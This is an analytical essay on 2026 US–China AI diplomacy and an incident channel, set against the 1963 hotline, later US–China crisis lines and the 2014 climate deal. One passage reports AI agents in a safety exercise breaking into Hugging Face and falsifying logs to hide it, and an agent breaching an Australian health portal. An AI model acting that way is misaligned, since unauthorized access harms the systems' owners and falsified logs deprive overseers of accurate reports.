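Bessent gave the fullest American account of the Dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither September text mentions such exchanges, and American officials had ruled out any technical collaboration before the Geneva meeting, so this would be a modest shift. He also said that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and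 China".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an hour of talks and much public warmth, including a brief hug at the foot of the aircraft stairs. The two governments' accounts of what the presidents decided on AI don't match well.

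Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. The exchange appears in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Bessent was more definite on CNBC the next day, saying both presidents hold that humans "should always be involved" when SI makes military decisions and that no major military action should be left to SI alone. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets beside Bessent's, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, the Chinese readout contains no specific limits on military systems.

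Bessent's military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. It covers far more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons but is weaker in form, because both governments published the Lima commitment, while one minister described this one on television.

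Even taken at face value, the understanding leaves open the main question of how involved a human must be. Centrum.cz asks whether approving an entire operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved" in the decision, so an army could honour Bessent's words and still have this problem.

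### What was working by late November

Few of these commitments were in operation a week after Shenzhen.

| Commitment | Did both governments put it in writing? | State by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Yes, in September | The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen; coverage of the summit mentions no separate session of officials |
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes, in September | Agreed, but not yet operating in mid-November |
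| Exchange of methods for testing models | No; Bessent described it in a speech | Planned |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | No; China's text has only general words on human control | No published rules or means of checking |
| "Minimal" guardrails | No; Trump mentioned them in an interview | Undefined, by Trump's own account |

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters for the information on the channel. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but until it opens, the two sides depend mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Three people who knew of the preparations said other talks would deal with ways to manage misuse.

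Military contacts moved faster over the same weeks. A working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, in Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The armed forces already had working groups, while the AI officials had to create theirs, so some of the delay over the AI channel may be ordinary administration. In Shenzhen the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", their general formula for managing the rivalry. Their next meeting was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

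### What alarmed the two governments

American officials attributed the change in May to Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. They told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over it in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. People in government and industry regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health care systems, so Anthropic had restricted access to it. Days before the summit, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it has with China in other sensitive fields. Sullivan said that the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

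This is good evidence for the enabling view, at least on the American side, because people close to the decision gave the alarm as their reason at the time. The evidence about Beijing is weaker, since it was American officials who said Beijing shared the alarm.

The alarm may also have combined two fears. Both governments could see what a tool like Mythos might do if criminals obtained it or if it behaved unpredictably. Beijing could also see that an American company had a means of attack that Chinese companies couldn't match. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". The first fear fits the shared-danger framing, while the second is much closer to the race framing. If the second fear helped persuade Beijing to talk, then fear of a rival can sometimes lead to talks as well as prevent them.

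In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI models during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These cases fit the shared-danger framing better than Mythos does, because the agents belonged to an American company and no hostile government sent them.

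The agents can't have given officials the idea of an emergency channel, because discussions about one were under way before the May summit and the subject had come up at Woodside in 2023. The agents may have helped turn the idea into a written commitment in September, though this is an inference from the order of events. Officials gave Mythos as their reason in May, but the published accounts of September contain no similar statement about the agents.

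### What an incident channel would need

The September texts contain no design for the channel, so experts have suggested several. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, would first have each government require its major AI companies by law to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff would run the channel, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes.

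The order matters because companies hold the facts about an AI incident. A president who learns that a missile has gone off course can call his counterpart at once, but an official can't report an AI incident that the developer hasn't noticed. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the most useful warning would have come a week late, even with a good connection between the capitals.

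The threshold is also hard to set. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met Triolo's threshold but could easily have missed Chan's. The Australian breach might have met neither, since it happened in a third country. A low threshold would mean frequent embarrassing messages, while a high one would keep the two sides from learning to use the channel on small incidents.

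Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. But the victim can't easily tell at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. A prompt message admitting an accident could prevent retaliation, but only if the recipient believes it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have strong reason to send the same message.

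Such a message could also reveal a good deal about what a country's systems can do and how they fail. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The commitment is the first between the US and China on AI that would require either side to give something up, and neither has yet had to do so. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a more basic conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them in its own system.

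### The race went on

Trump reached these agreements without dropping the language of leadership. Before the September summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi's remarks at the White House had a different emphasis. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He also said they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. Chinese officials have used similar wording to object to chip controls, so Xi was probably complaining about the controls as well as offering to cooperate.

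The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though he acknowledged that it had some bad elements.

Bessent used both framings within a few days. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he presented the military understanding with Xi as an important result of the trip, and also argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. His argument about the laboratories is a clear example of race framing.

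In the week before Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase, but said preparations for the leaders' meeting were continuing.

The Commerce Department also introduced rules in November that restrict Chinese companies from renting time on advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been using them this way. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

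Domestic politics partly explains the timing of the rules, which came after Republican losses in the midterm elections and a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia had strengthened advocates of a harder line on China. Beijing complained that the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. Washington still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China, so its policy was not a complete blockade.

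### How the three views fare

In 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue and wrote matching sentences about an incident channel, while Trump talked about leadership and his officials tightened the chip rules. If race framing made agreement impossible, 2026 should have looked like 2025. The agreements are strong evidence against that view for official talks and joint statements. They are weaker evidence against it for incident channels, because the two sides have agreed to have one but haven't opened it.

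The blocking view has also lost some of its best evidence at the lowest level. Mehta's remark about the lack of support for formal talks appeared in the week of the Beijing summit, and within days Trump had agreed to hold some. Mehta may have been right about the mood in Washington, but it did not stop Trump from agreeing. When leaders make the large decisions on China themselves, a framing that most officials accept can matter less than what has frightened the leader.

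The evidence still allows a weaker claim, that the race framing delayed agreement and keeps it shallow. The 2025 record is ambiguous on delay, because the administration's lack of worry about AI would by itself explain the lapse. The talks also resumed after a scare while the race framing was still in place, as one would expect from Sullivan's explanation. The evidence on depth is stronger and more direct, because Trump gave American leadership as his reason for not wanting more guardrails.

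Yet his reason does not show whether the race framing caused him to resist binding limits. A president who rejects any international regulation of AI would probably resist them even if China had no AI industry. In that case his resistance was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it and removing one would have changed nothing. Trump's wish to stay ahead may also come from the rivalry itself, in which case a different vocabulary would not have changed it.

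The symptom view explains the general pattern well. All three agreements came at summits that also covered tariffs, Boeing orders and farm goods, when relations were the warmest they had been for some years. On China's September list, the AI provision sits between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Good relations probably made the agreements possible, but they explain the timing less well. Trump and Xi had met in Busan more than six months before the Beijing summit, but AI talks did not resume until Mythos had alarmed officials. Most plausibly, the thaw provided the occasion and the alarm put AI on the agenda, so the symptom view and the enabling view are both partly right.

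Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who formerly worked at the National Security Council, said at a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still saw value in the talks, because they could build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

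McGuire's argument is a version of the symptom view that explains the mechanism. A country that expects to close the gap has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place, and kinder language from Washington wouldn't change that. The argument also implies that the ceiling would move if China's expectations changed. Remler reports that leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain that they have too little computing power, and that some say they may never catch their American competitors. If China's political leaders became as pessimistic, they might want limits on the most advanced systems more than they do now. They might also just bargain harder for chips, as they did in Geneva.

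The outcome in Shenzhen is consistent with McGuire's estimate, though only weakly, since two months is a short time. The presidents used broader language than in September but added nothing on AI that both governments put in writing. The incident channel is a better test of his estimate because it is the most demanding thing the two sides have agreed to, and they would have to run it while the November chip rules take effect.

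## The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and the later US–China lines

The AI incident channel of September 2026 extends an old kind of agreement to AI. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons aimed at each other, set up an emergency line that still works today. The lines that Washington and Beijing have set up since 1998 have a much worse record, for reasons that long predate talk of an AI race.

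### Proposals before the Cuban crisis

The idea of the hotline is older than the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which is the usual explanation for it. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, suggested to American officials that they set up a direct link. In 1960 Gorkin raised it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and with John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both were interested. Kennedy was interested even though he was campaigning that year on the claim that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. This "missile gap", which turned out not to exist, is about as close as the Cold War came to today's race framing.

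Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone connection at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody brought it up there. A crisis over Berlin the next month revived the State Department's interest. In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the Soviet Union included a similar provision in its own draft that summer.

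Both governments had proposed a link before the Cuban missile crisis, but each had put it in a draft treaty on general disarmament that neither expected the other to sign soon. According to the State Department history on Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet measures "were not separable from the rest of the Soviet program". The US military and the State Department may also have resisted a hotline. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, a publisher's blog post, says that they turned down a 1961 recommendation for one. This claim is hard to reconcile with Rusk's advice to Kennedy, so it deserves little weight.

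### Slow messages and a quick agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through embassies and radio stations. A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy's cable with the translation is marked 7 p.m. (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). One of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to process, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). On 28 October Kennedy answered a Soviet broadcast and explained that the official text had not yet reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). At one point his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

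On 12 December 1962 American diplomats in Geneva submitted a paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. They now said that governments could adopt its measures separately, so the hotline no longer depended on the disarmament treaty. Miller (2020) reports in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the Soviet Union announced its acceptance on 5 April 1963, and that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban missile crisis. The two sides signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

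The Moscow–Washington hotline was a teletype link, not a red telephone. A machine at each end printed text typed at the other. The hotline's designers rejected a voice line because they feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations, and thought leaders would choose their words more carefully in writing. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the line was "for use in time of emergency", and each government promised to keep its part running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

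Most of the remaining text is about equipment. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and gave the other four sets of machines to print it. Each also prepared the coding tapes the other needed to read its messages and delivered them through the embassies.

Neither government promised to send a message or to answer one. The American paper of December 1962 had advised against listing in advance all the situations that would justify using the line. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents later named some circumstances for using the hotline and called for notice of activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misread. Moscow and Washington therefore had a working line for eight years before they agreed on much of what to report over it.

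### Was the crisis necessary?

Without the Cuban crisis, there would still have been two interested leaders, similar proposals from both sides, and diplomats already meeting in Geneva. The crisis seems to have made the two sides willing to treat the link as a separate deal. More than four years of trying had not produced an agreement, and after the crisis it took eight months. Still, a diplomat might well have proposed a separate deal without a scare, since the link cost very little and neither side lost anything by it. The shock was therefore probably necessary for an agreement in 1963, but perhaps not for one by the end of the decade.

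But a counterfactual has to be consistent with whatever it holds fixed, a requirement called cotenability. Removing the crisis while keeping the better relations of spring 1963 probably violates this requirement, because the crisis helped to bring those relations about. In a conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy spoke of a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war and presented the link as a way to avoid dangerous delays and misreadings. Without the Cuban crisis, he may well not have given that speech, in which case a separate deal on the link looks less likely too.

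The case is good evidence for the enabling view, but the kind of alarm mattered. The Berlin crisis of 1961 was also frightening, and it got the State Department interested without producing an agreement. The two leaders learned a specific lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, because both had personally waited for messages while the danger grew. They also saw that they shared a danger, war by mistake, in addition to the danger each posed to the other. The American paper dealt with that shared danger, in a year when each government still described the other as a mortal enemy. Threat language about a rival therefore does not prevent a narrow agreement on communication, at least if leaders have recently had a reason to want one.

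### The first serious use

The hotline carried no substantive message for almost four years. In May 1967 the Soviet Union gave Egypt false information about Israeli troop movements, and Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran, but neither leader used the line. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 that morning, and the two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. Messages traveled much faster than they had in 1962. President Lyndon Johnson's first reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), left Washington at 8:57 a.m. and arrived in Moscow at 8:59.

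It is less clear whether the hotline made the crisis safer. Simon and Simon think the first Soviet message was oddly vague for an emergency, and they suspect that Moscow drafted it before the war to gain time for its Arab allies. The exchange of 8 June was much closer to the hotline's intended purpose. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American ship, Johnson wrote to Kosygin about it before rumours or radar could mislead anyone. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had.

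Two days later Kosygin used the same line for an ultimatum. He wrote that if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would take the actions it thought necessary, "including military". Johnson ordered the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, but his replies contained no counter-threat. The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Miller concludes that the line intensified the crisis at its most dangerous moment, and that it can calm or worsen a crisis depending on what leaders send through it.

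Simon and Simon also describe a drawback that few people had foreseen. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to find out over lunch how Washington would react if Soviet forces stepped in, but by the time he met his American contact, the leaders had already settled the matter. A fast line can let leaders settle a matter before slower conversations show them what the other side would really do. Johnson and Kosygin were nonetheless pleased with the hotline, and Johnson told Kosygin at their summit two weeks later that it had helped.

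### The lines between Washington and Beijing

In March 1971, months before Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing, a member of his staff suggested offering China a hotline. The Chinese, he argued, could "easily accept this proposal" without attaching political conditions. The two governments did not agree on a line between their leaders until April 1998. The agreement followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China test-fired missiles near the island and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Relations had since recovered. President Jiang Zemin had recently visited Washington, and President Bill Clinton was soon to visit Beijing. The crisis and the improvement in relations may both have helped.

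In January of the same year the two defence departments signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), which officials call the MMCA. It provides for annual meetings of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings if both sides want them. It contains no emergency line and no rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. A side that can't take part need only give written notice. The Office of International Information Programs (2002), an American government agency, described a meeting in April 2002, more than four years after the signing, as the third annual one. Ross (2015), writing about a Japan–China mechanism reportedly modelled on the MMCA, objects that it opens a path for dialogue but creates no common commitment to refrain from provocation. In 2008 the two defence ministries added their own telephone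 link.

Both sides had reason to regret the gaps. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

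By then China had already deliberately cut back military contact. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings, and suspended cooperation on climate and drugs. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing also suspended the hotline. The published list of measures included the meetings but not the hotline, though the balloon episode suggests that this made little practical difference. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to resume military contact, but the two sides have used it sparingly.

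Since then, officials have repeatedly agreed to things that earlier officials had already agreed to. Defense-Aerospace (2020) reported that a crisis communications working group, meeting by video in October 2020, agreed that timely communication in a crisis is important. Five years later, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed they should set up military channels. After the September 2026 summit, the two governments promised to finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. If the working group that met in Washington in November is the one from 2020, it has held four meetings in six years.

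### Why Beijing distrusts crisis lines

Chinese officials and scholars often compare a crisis line to a seat belt for a driver who insists on speeding. Most dangerous encounters between the two militaries happen off China's coast, where American ships and aircraft conduct surveillance. In this view, if a line makes these encounters safer, the United States will feel free to have more of them. Chinese statements about crisis talks therefore often bring up American behaviour. When the two navies discussed safety in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military used its account of the meeting to oppose "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", as CGTN (2026) reported.

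Another reason is that uncertainty can help the weaker side. An American commander who doesn't know how China will react may keep his distance, and a call could remove some of that doubt. Beijing also tends to treat contact as something a rival earns through good conduct, as the reply about the balloon suggests, and withholding it is an easy way to punish. Outside specialists usually add that a Chinese officer can't safely say much to an American until the Communist Party leadership has settled on a position, which takes longest when a call would be most useful.

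Some people in China do support hotlines. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the Global Times in November 2026 that they would help keep the region stable, and Xi called that week for crisis communication mechanisms. Some Americans also have doubts about hotlines. Miller cites Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who warned in 2020 that they can be used for propaganda and deception.

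The seat-belt argument could carry over to AI. If Chinese leaders believe that American laboratories are taking the largest risks, they might see an incident channel as a way to make those risks more tolerable while the Americans stay ahead. That belief would have more to do with who is ahead than with how Washington talks about AI. The unanswered calls of 2001 can't be an effect of AI race framing, and a visit to Taiwan set off the suspension of 2022. The US–China record on incident channels therefore gives the symptom view solid support, though the race framing might still worsen a problem that already existed.

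Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take a more hopeful view of the same history. They recommend a standing AI dialogue that borrows from the MMCA, with agreed definitions of incidents, routine information exchange, notification procedures and follow-up reviews. They think the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks that both find useful. The MMCA talks did resume after 2022, with meetings in May and November 2026. But they had stopped when Beijing was angry about something else, and an AI channel that shuts down during a Taiwan crisis would be unavailable when an AI accident is easiest to mistake for an attack.

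The Moscow line has stayed in operation through every quarrel since 1963, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when President Jimmy Carter claimed to have used it for the toughest message of his presidency. The shared scare behind the line may not explain its durability, so this record is weak support for the enabling view. The US–China leaders' line also followed a scare, over Taiwan, and the two pairs of countries differ in much else. The Soviet Union was a near-equal in nuclear arms and did not face daily American patrols on the scale that China does. Moscow also left its line unused in May 1967, when that suited it.

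### From a line to a limit

The hotline did not require either side to give up a weapon, and each could easily check it by seeing whether the machine printed. The White House (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider agreements would follow. Schelling had seen it as a first step towards many more measures for calming crises, but wrote in 1984 that it had not led to many. A government that accepts an AI incident channel shows that it fears accidents, but it may still want to build the most powerful systems as fast as possible.

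Within weeks of the hotline agreement, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both came out of the same scare and the same improvement in relations, so the hotline deserves little credit for the treaty. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. Some signs of AI development, such as a data centre's size and power use, are also visible from outside, but they reveal little about what a model trained there can do.

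## The US–China climate announcement of 2014

On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national targets for greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions come from almost every part of an economy, so the two governments were bargaining over something far costlier than a teletype link. The deal only partly deserves its reputation as cooperation without a threat narrative. If it fully deserved that reputation, it would be a very good precedent for people who want AI talks without race framing.

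### Two targets side by side

In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025 and to make best efforts to reach 28%. China said it "intends" to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030, to make best efforts to peak earlier, and to raise non-fossil fuels to around 20% of its primary energy by 2030.

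The announcement set out parallel national targets and was not a treaty. The presidents described them as their "respective" actions, and neither country's target depended on the other's. The text contains no penalty for missing a target and no provision for inspection. The main Chinese target sets a date for emissions to peak but no limit on their level, so China could miss it only by peaking late.

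On paper the targets were demanding. Obama had already aimed to bring U.S. emissions about 17% below the 2005 level by 2020. Reaching 26% below five years later would require cutting emissions by $1-(0.74/0.83)^{1/5}$, or about 2.3%, a year, and reaching 28% would require 2.8%. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* compares this with 1.2% a year between 2005 and 2020. It also estimates that China would need 800–1,000 gigawatts of new non-fossil capacity, close to the total U.S. generating capacity at the time.

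Yet each government expected to meet its target through policies it already wanted. According to the same fact sheet, the American cuts were achievable under existing law, and Washington expected China to peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms and its plans to reduce air pollution. The announcement was a joint statement with numerical targets, which is more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons but less than checked limits, the highest of the four levels of agreement.

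### From Copenhagen to Beijing

Five years earlier, the UN climate conference in Copenhagen had ended with a political statement instead of a binding deal. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, describes a fiery impasse between the United States and China, which together emitted nearly 40% of the world's greenhouse gases that year. Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, accused rich countries of conspiring to divide the developing ones. The two governments acknowledged the problem but disagreed about who should bear the cost, and talk of a race had little to do with it. Removing race framing is therefore not enough to produce an agreement.

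Todd Stern, Xie's American counterpart, had suggested to Xie in March 2009 that climate could become a "positive pillar" of a difficult relationship. Xie neither agreed nor disagreed, Stern recalls in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*. After Copenhagen they made progress "bit by bit". In June 2013 Obama and Xi met in California and agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), industrial gases that trap a great deal of heat. This was a fairly easy first success for the two leaders, because HFCs were a much smaller issue than carbon dioxide and industry had alternatives to them.

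The fullest account of what followed is *How a deal was sealed* by Jeff Goodell, who interviewed Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser, within weeks of the announcement. According to Goodell, Stern telephoned Xie in February 2014 to ask whether a joint public statement was possible, and Secretary of State John Kerry raised the idea with Xi a few days later. Podesta said the Chinese leaders found it interesting, "but they were not eager to pursue it". In a more modest joint statement, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2014) published on 15 February, the two sides promised to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020.

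Obama wrote privately to Xi in March. In June his Environmental Protection Agency proposed cutting power plants' carbon emissions by 30% from the 2005 level by 2030, which let American negotiators show Beijing that they had something to offer. Even so, Chinese officials told them that summer that a deal might have to wait until 2015. Obama sent a second letter in early September. Later that month, Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli told him in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to announce the deal around the time of November's Asia-Pacific summit in Beijing.

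China gave its numbers only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030 but learned that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had already approved the 2030 date. They pressed China to publish its internal goal of 20% non-fossil energy because they feared critics would say that China had promised nothing for 16 years. China wanted wording that preserved the distinction between the duties of rich and developing countries. Each side got most of what it had asked for in the final days. According to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014), it wasn't clear until shortly before Obama's departure that the two governments would make a joint announcement.

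Xie's version begins with Zhang's message in September and leaves out the earlier American approaches. In Dialogue Earth's *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China's chief climate negotiator*, he says both sides understood from the start that each country would decide its own target, "which put both sides at ease". Another English edition of the same interview, Hu's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*, is vaguer on this point, but the word "respective" in the announcement supports the Dialogue Earth wording. All three men had reasons to make the deal sound like a triumph, and none of them describes what the Standing Committee discussed. They do agree that the deal was finished late, that the leaders were personally involved and that the two sides had months of private contact.

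Keeping the talks private probably helped, because critics couldn't accuse Obama of weakness over a negotiation they didn't know about, and he had already announced the deal by the time Republicans objected. Stern and Xie also knew each other unusually well. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern guesses that they met more than a hundred times, and he mentions a dinner at his house and a baseball game in Chicago. He says the friendship helped each man see what the other needed, but doesn't claim that it made the deal. The AI delegations in Geneva in 2024 were meeting for the first time, after both governments had told the press what they wanted.

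### Who called climate change a threat

The announcement opens by describing climate change as "one of the greatest threats facing humanity" and then calls on the two countries to work together "for the common good". Later, the presidents say that tackling climate change will strengthen national and international security. Lan (2014), *China, US promise to reduce emissions*, printed the same text in China Daily, so readers of the Chinese press could see this language too. Both presidents therefore endorsed a threat narrative, but the threat was the climate rather than the other country, which makes this shared-danger framing.

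On 16 February 2014, the day after the joint statement in Beijing, Secretary of State John Kerry used the language of weapons to argue for cooperation on climate change. In a speech in Jakarta, he called it "perhaps the world's most fearsome weapon of mass destruction". Defense One's *Kerry Calls Climate Change a Threat to National Security* (2014) quotes his argument that the United States would not be safe if it secured its own nuclear weapons while other countries let terrorists obtain theirs, and that in the same way all countries had to deal with emissions together.

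Beijing refused to use that language in the UN Security Council. When the Council held its first debate on climate change in April 2007, China's representative, Liu Zhenmin, said the subject might have some security implications but was "in essence an issue of sustainable development". He said the Council lacked expertise and asked that the meeting lead to no documents or follow-up. His successor took the same position in 2011. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the Council's failure to agree on a statement "pathetic", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications* (2011). The members adopted a weaker text that afternoon, about "possible" security implications.

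China held to this position after the Paris Agreement of 2015, the global climate pact that the Beijing announcement was meant to prepare for. In 2021 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution that would have made climate risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. According to Security Council Report (2021), an organization that follows the Council's work, China, India and Russia objected that the resolution would "only serve to sow the seeds of discord" among UN members. Twelve members voted in favour, China abstained, and two voted against, including Russia, whose vote was a veto (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*).

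China called climate change one of the greatest threats to humanity but opposed treating it as a security matter. Its objection was at least partly about money and authority. The choice of forum affects who has to pay, because in the UN climate talks China could rely on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", by which the countries that industrialized first owe the most. The Security Council has no such principle, and most developing countries have no seat there. China accepted warnings about the danger when they came without a new body to act on them.

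The United States wasn't consistent either. In the 2007 debate, George W. Bush's ambassador spoke of "serious challenges" and investment in clean coal, and said good government was the most effective way to strengthen security. The stronger language came with Obama's administration and had not persuaded Republicans in Congress.

Yet neither country took the extraordinary measures in 2014 that full securitization would have allowed. Obama relied on regulations under existing law, which opponents could challenge in court, and Xie said China would write its targets into ordinary five-year plans. American leaders tried to securitize the climate in their language, but the two countries cooperated through normal politics.

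The vocabulary was also in use too early to explain the timing of the 2014 announcement. France told the Security Council in 2007 that climate change was among the principal threats to the future of humankind, yet the Copenhagen conference failed two years later. A simple enabling view, in which stronger warnings lead to agreement, fits this sequence poorly.

### Reasons at home

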